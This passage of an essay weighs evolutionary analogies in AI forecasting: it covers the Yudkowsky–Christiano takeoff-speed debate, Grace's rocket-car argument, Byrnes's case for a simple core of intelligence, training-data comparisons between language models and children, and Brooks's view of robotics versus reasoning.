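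He also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, our competitors should have caught up. Millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over by having far better poison than the rest, but one species is far ahead in intelligence. If full grammar had been much harder to evolve than a simple language of unconnected words, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve the simple language while our ancestors were evolving grammar.

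One reply is that selection for intelligence became much stronger in the human line, which kept progress steady even as further gains became harder. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably did become stronger, but says this can't reconcile steady progress with sharply diminishing returns. A mutation with a tenth of the advantage is a tenth as likely to spread and takes ten times as long to do so. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen very far, evolution would nearly have stopped.

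This shows only that improvements kept helping people to have children, not that each one added as much to their ability to think as the last. Yudkowsky allows that the two can differ when people compete for mates by seeming clever, because a tiny difference in cleverness can then bring a large reproductive advantage. Culture could have a similar effect, since a slightly better memory is more useful in a group that knows how to make fifty tools than in one that can make two. Fitness gains could therefore have stayed steady while improvements to the learning algorithm got smaller.

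The argument about competitors is also weak, because Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and survived until about 40,000 years ago. The present gap between humans and all other animals therefore partly reflects the extinction of our closest relatives. Brain growth was also less smooth than Yudkowsky suggests, since Gingerich's fossils show long periods with little change.

Even if evolution never ran into diminishing returns, AI research could. AI developers can train models on human text, which evolution lacked, and they might make quick progress until they need something the text doesn't contain.

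### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, expected a more gradual transition. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he argued that someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the best one, and that a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already transform the economy. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* points out that even with such a definition of a gradual transition, it can be hard to tell a break in a trend from random variation.

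*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as the successor to Robin Hanson, who had defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky ten years earlier.

Chimpanzees are an apparent counterexample to Christiano's view. They are only slightly worse than humans by most biological measures, yet no chimpanzee does even a small fraction of a scientist's work. His answer, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, is that chimpanzees were not selected for doing science. A chimpanzee has to find fruit, climb trees and get along with other chimpanzees, and these tasks overlap only a little with making technology. Simple changes that selection would not have favoured might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at making technology.

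Selection can also change direction quickly. Once our ancestors relied on tools and teaching, it began to favour abilities that had hardly mattered before. Christiano adds that natural selection can't favour traits that will help only an animal's distant descendants, and that it rewards individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits their whole group. An AI company, by contrast, can reward usefulness from the beginning. If chimpanzees had been selected for research ability for millions of years, they might already have been fairly useful research assistants when humans appeared.

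A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* agrees that simple changes to a chimpanzee could greatly improve its ability to accumulate culture, since humans did evolve. The question for AI is whether engineers will miss equally simple and powerful changes. A large industry that tests thousands of ideas is less likely to miss them than natural selection, which tests mutations at random. But researchers can all look in the same wrong place, and they may change what they are trying to build.

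In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope disputes a related argument. Its supporters say that evolution improved animals slowly until it produced human minds, which then improved their own abilities far faster than evolution could. They expect something similar to happen inside an AI during training. Pope replies that natural selection shaped only the way brains learn, and most of what each animal learned died with it. Progress sped up enormously when people began to pass on much more of what they had learned. AI training changes a model's knowledge and skills directly, and developers already pass on the results of earlier work through data, so he sees no comparable loss of learning that an AI could prevent to speed up its progress.

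So far, the record favours Christiano. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and each was more useful than the one before. Several companies built similar systems, and the work took large teams and expensive computers. But Yudkowsky's main claim was about machines that can redesign themselves without much human help, and we can't infer from gradual progress before that point how fast progress would be afterwards.

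### Similar brains and difficult designs

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) rejects a popular argument for sudden AI progress. The argument is that the least and most intelligent people have nearly identical brains, so the range of human intelligence must be narrow and AI will cross it almost at once. Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, responds with an analogy to a yard full of rocket cars. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. Mending one of the slow cars might take an afternoon. But someone who has just built a first car that goes two miles an hour is centuries of engineering away from a rocket car, even though that car is as fast as a broken rocket car.

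A person with a severe mental impairment may have nearly all of the human design, with part of it unable to work. Grace notes that the brain of someone who has just died can also look much like a living one, yet AI did not quickly surpass living people after matching the dead person's lack of ability. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, we would see a wide range of ability whether the design was easy or hard to improve.

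Evidence from games gives her conclusion some support. In the comments on a later essay about AI, *Foom & Doom 1*, one critic notes that chess and Go programs both took many years to go from weak human play to the best human play. He estimates that taking a Go program from skilled play to far above the world champion needs 30 to 300 times as much computation. That increase is modest by the AI industry's standards, but it is not an instant jump.

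Grace's argument applies less well to chimpanzees. A healthy chimpanzee is not a damaged human, and in a comment below her post she accepts that the gap between the best chimpanzee and the best human seems to come from improvements in design. She says this design gap should be fairly small if selection for intelligence was weak after the two lineages split. Her rocket car example still shows that two machines can perform equally badly even though one is much harder to fix than the other. An AI might match a chimpanzee on a set of tests without having anything like its brain, and there would then be no reason to expect it to be six million years of evolution away from a human.

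### Is there a simple core still to find?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, gives the best-known recent argument for a simple algorithm in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He defends the idea that a small group could suddenly build superhuman AI on modest hardware, a jump known in slang as "foom." Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that these models lack, and that they make up for it with vast amounts of computation and human effort.

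Byrnes cites the human brain as proof that such a core exists. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections and is repeated across about 100 million similar units. In support, he adds that the design of the entire brain has to fit in our rather small genome and that not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet this one design, without modification, enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.

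He guesses that someone could train a human-level system on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that language models took in 2022. Once a system of this new type did anything impressive, he expects it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to make it far better than people at almost everything. He thinks, without much confidence, that such a system is 5 to 25 years away.

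Byrnes answers the objection that nobody has found such an algorithm by arguing that good ideas can be simple and still take a long time to find. Suitcases went without wheels for decades, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might turn out to be elegant even though mathematicians have looked for one since 1859. This is a fair reply, but it also removes any reason to expect the discovery soon, since researchers who have missed a simple design for 70 years could miss it for another 70.

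The evolutionary part of his case has the same gap as the original argument, between steps 3 and 4. The small number of changes since humans split from chimpanzees can't show that the design the two species share is simple, so he depends on the genome and the cortex. The genome allows a program of tens of megabytes, which is much larger than a simple core. The uniformity of the cortex is better evidence, although other parts of the brain may also be essential. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who has worked on models of the basal ganglia suspects that language models already do roughly what the cortex does, and that the older regions beneath the cortex hold what language models lack.

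The critic who discussed Go also objects more generally that modern language models took many years of research to reach their present level, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core. He says a new approach would probably also begin with an inefficient version that needed a thousand times as much computation as a brain. Companies could run that version in their existing data centres, perhaps combined with a language model, long before it fitted on a gaming computer.

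Another commenter uses evolution to argue against the idea of a sudden breakthrough. Natural selection moves in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Engineers who rebuild it should therefore see benefits before they finish. The commenter concedes that one innovation might provide most of the total benefit. Someone else compares the brain to a modern steam engine, which developed through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but which may do nothing if you copy it one part at a time until you fit the last part.

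Byrnes accepts that earlier versions may exist, but expects them to look unimpressive beside language models until the work is almost complete. He might be right, since early versions of a technology are often worse than the mature product they later replace. But evolution doesn't particularly support his figure of 30 person-years, and the steps in the brain's history are some evidence against it.

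### What short training programs show

Language models are now the best evidence we have about whether a short program can learn to be intelligent. Andrej Karpathy's program nanoGPT can train a small version of GPT-2, and its two main files together contain about 600 lines. It relies on a much larger standard software library, but most of that library makes the calculations fast or supports other uses. The underlying mathematics would fit in a short document.

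The trained model is far larger than the training code. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the entire human genome. Meta trained the model on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The code can't produce the model without that text, so the fact that the code is short doesn't show that the model has a short description.

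These facts support the claim that intelligence is simple only in the sense that its learning algorithm is short. Such algorithms take a lot of computation to run, and they were hard to find. Researchers had worked on neural networks for more than sixty years before one could hold a good conversation. Salamon and colleagues had expected that people would be able to understand machines built on simple principles, but people can explain only part of what happens inside a trained language model, even though they understand the training procedure well.

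Even the claim about short learning algorithms needs some caution. Before releasing a model, companies add a great deal to the basic recipe by filtering the text, paying people to write and judge answers, and building thousands of practice tasks. Some of this is like a school curriculum, but some of it corrects weaknesses in the algorithm. Byrnes takes the amount of extra work as a sign that something is missing.

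A commenter on his essay draws the opposite lesson. Several quite different designs, including Mamba and RWKV, do about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models. If the details of the algorithm matter so little, the commenter argues, most of the gains probably come from more data and computation, and there may be no secret algorithm left to find in the cortex. Another commenter replies that all these designs could share the same limitation. Either way, the comparison suggests that a fairly wide range of short programs can learn from text, which would make it easy for a search to find one.

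### How much do models and children need to learn from?

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Researchers who organise the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

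Children also see, hear and touch things. A human eye sends the brain roughly a megabyte per second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 60 terabytes through each eye, about as much data as the text used to train Llama. But children who are born blind also learn to speak well, so images can't be what makes up for the missing words.

The best models in the BabyLM competition learn grammar surprisingly well from 100 million words. This fits Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate that grammar is a tiny part of what speakers know about their language. Such models contain much less information about the world than larger models and are poor at reasoning. A 13-year-old who has encountered the same number of words can follow an argument, learn a card game from a few minutes' explanation and notice when a story makes no sense.

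One possible explanation is that children start with knowledge from evolution, but the size of the genome limits how much they could inherit. The genome's useful part, about 60 megabytes, could hold about 10 million words of text, a tenth of what a child hears by 13 and a millionth of Llama's training text. To make up for the trillions of missing words, genes would have to provide something more valuable per byte than facts, such as a better learning rule or a tendency to pay attention to faces, voices and the results of one's own actions.

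AI researchers have disagreed about how to compare evolution with training. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Karpathy called pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a crude version of evolution. He noted that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, which it can't have learned from experience. On the same podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and learning during a person's lifetime, because a model starts with much less built in than a baby does.

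If they are right, comparing a model with a child is unfair, because the model's training has to make up for half a billion years of animal evolution as well as for childhood. But the model also has an advantage that no animal had, because its training text contains what people have already worked out.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued more directly from the dates of human evolution on the podcast in November 2025. He thought evolution could explain why people learn to see and move so efficiently, since our ancestors had done both for hundreds of millions of years. Reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, but people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concluded that humans probably have a better learning algorithm in general.

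Sutskever's argument is one of the most reasonable uses of recency in the debate, and it gives a good reason to think that much more efficient learning is possible. It doesn't show that the algorithm is short, because hundreds of millions of years of selection for learning in general could have made it very elaborate. People may also find programming easier because it uses older abilities, such as following instructions and imagining where objects go.

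### Did Brooks have the order right?

Brooks argued that seeing and moving must be hard because they took so long to evolve, and that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can do both. He has turned out to be partly right. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By autumn 2026, AI systems were proving results that no mathematician had proved.

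Household robots are much further behind. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never seen, but they made frequent mistakes that a person wouldn't make. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it couldn't do alone. The order of difficulty for machines is nearly the reverse of what it is for people, since a ten-year-old can load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen but can't prove a new theorem.

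Brooks was wrong that engineers would have to build machines that could perceive and act before they could build ones that reason, because language models learned to reason without first learning to move. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, and that text is full of descriptions of a world those people could see and touch. Their success therefore doesn't refute his claim that reason was a small step for an animal that could already perceive and act.

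The age of an ability is also a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. Recognising objects is an ancient ability, but by 2015 neural networks made fewer errors than a trained person on a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. The supply of data explains which abilities are hard for machines at least as well as evolution does. Billions of photographs and trillions of words were on the internet when companies began to train on them, but there was no comparable record of what hands feel and do while washing up. Robots also learn slowly because they have to practise in real time and can break things.

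Byrnes would expect a better learning algorithm to remove this difference. He notes that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours with the brains they already have. If one general system could learn housework and mathematics equally fast, the gap between them today would be due to current methods rather than the tasks themselves. That is a useful test of his theory, though a robot that needed millions of hours of recordings to learn housework wouldn't pass it.

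### Do forecasters still use evolution?

Evolution plays a much smaller part in AI forecasts now than it did in Cotra's report. Forecasters can now measure AI directly, which they could hardly do when the best systems only played games or completed sentences. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, relied mainly on trends in the length of tasks that AI agents could complete and on estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research. Such trends can also mislead, but they concern the systems being forecast.

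The lifetime estimate has held up better than the other two. One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a human lifetime of computation takes roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $200,000 to run in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Many groups could afford experiments at this scale. The commenter thinks this alone shouldn't raise the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25 per cent. The estimate depends on how much a brain computes as a person grows up, so it would be the same if humans had taken a hundred times as long to evolve.
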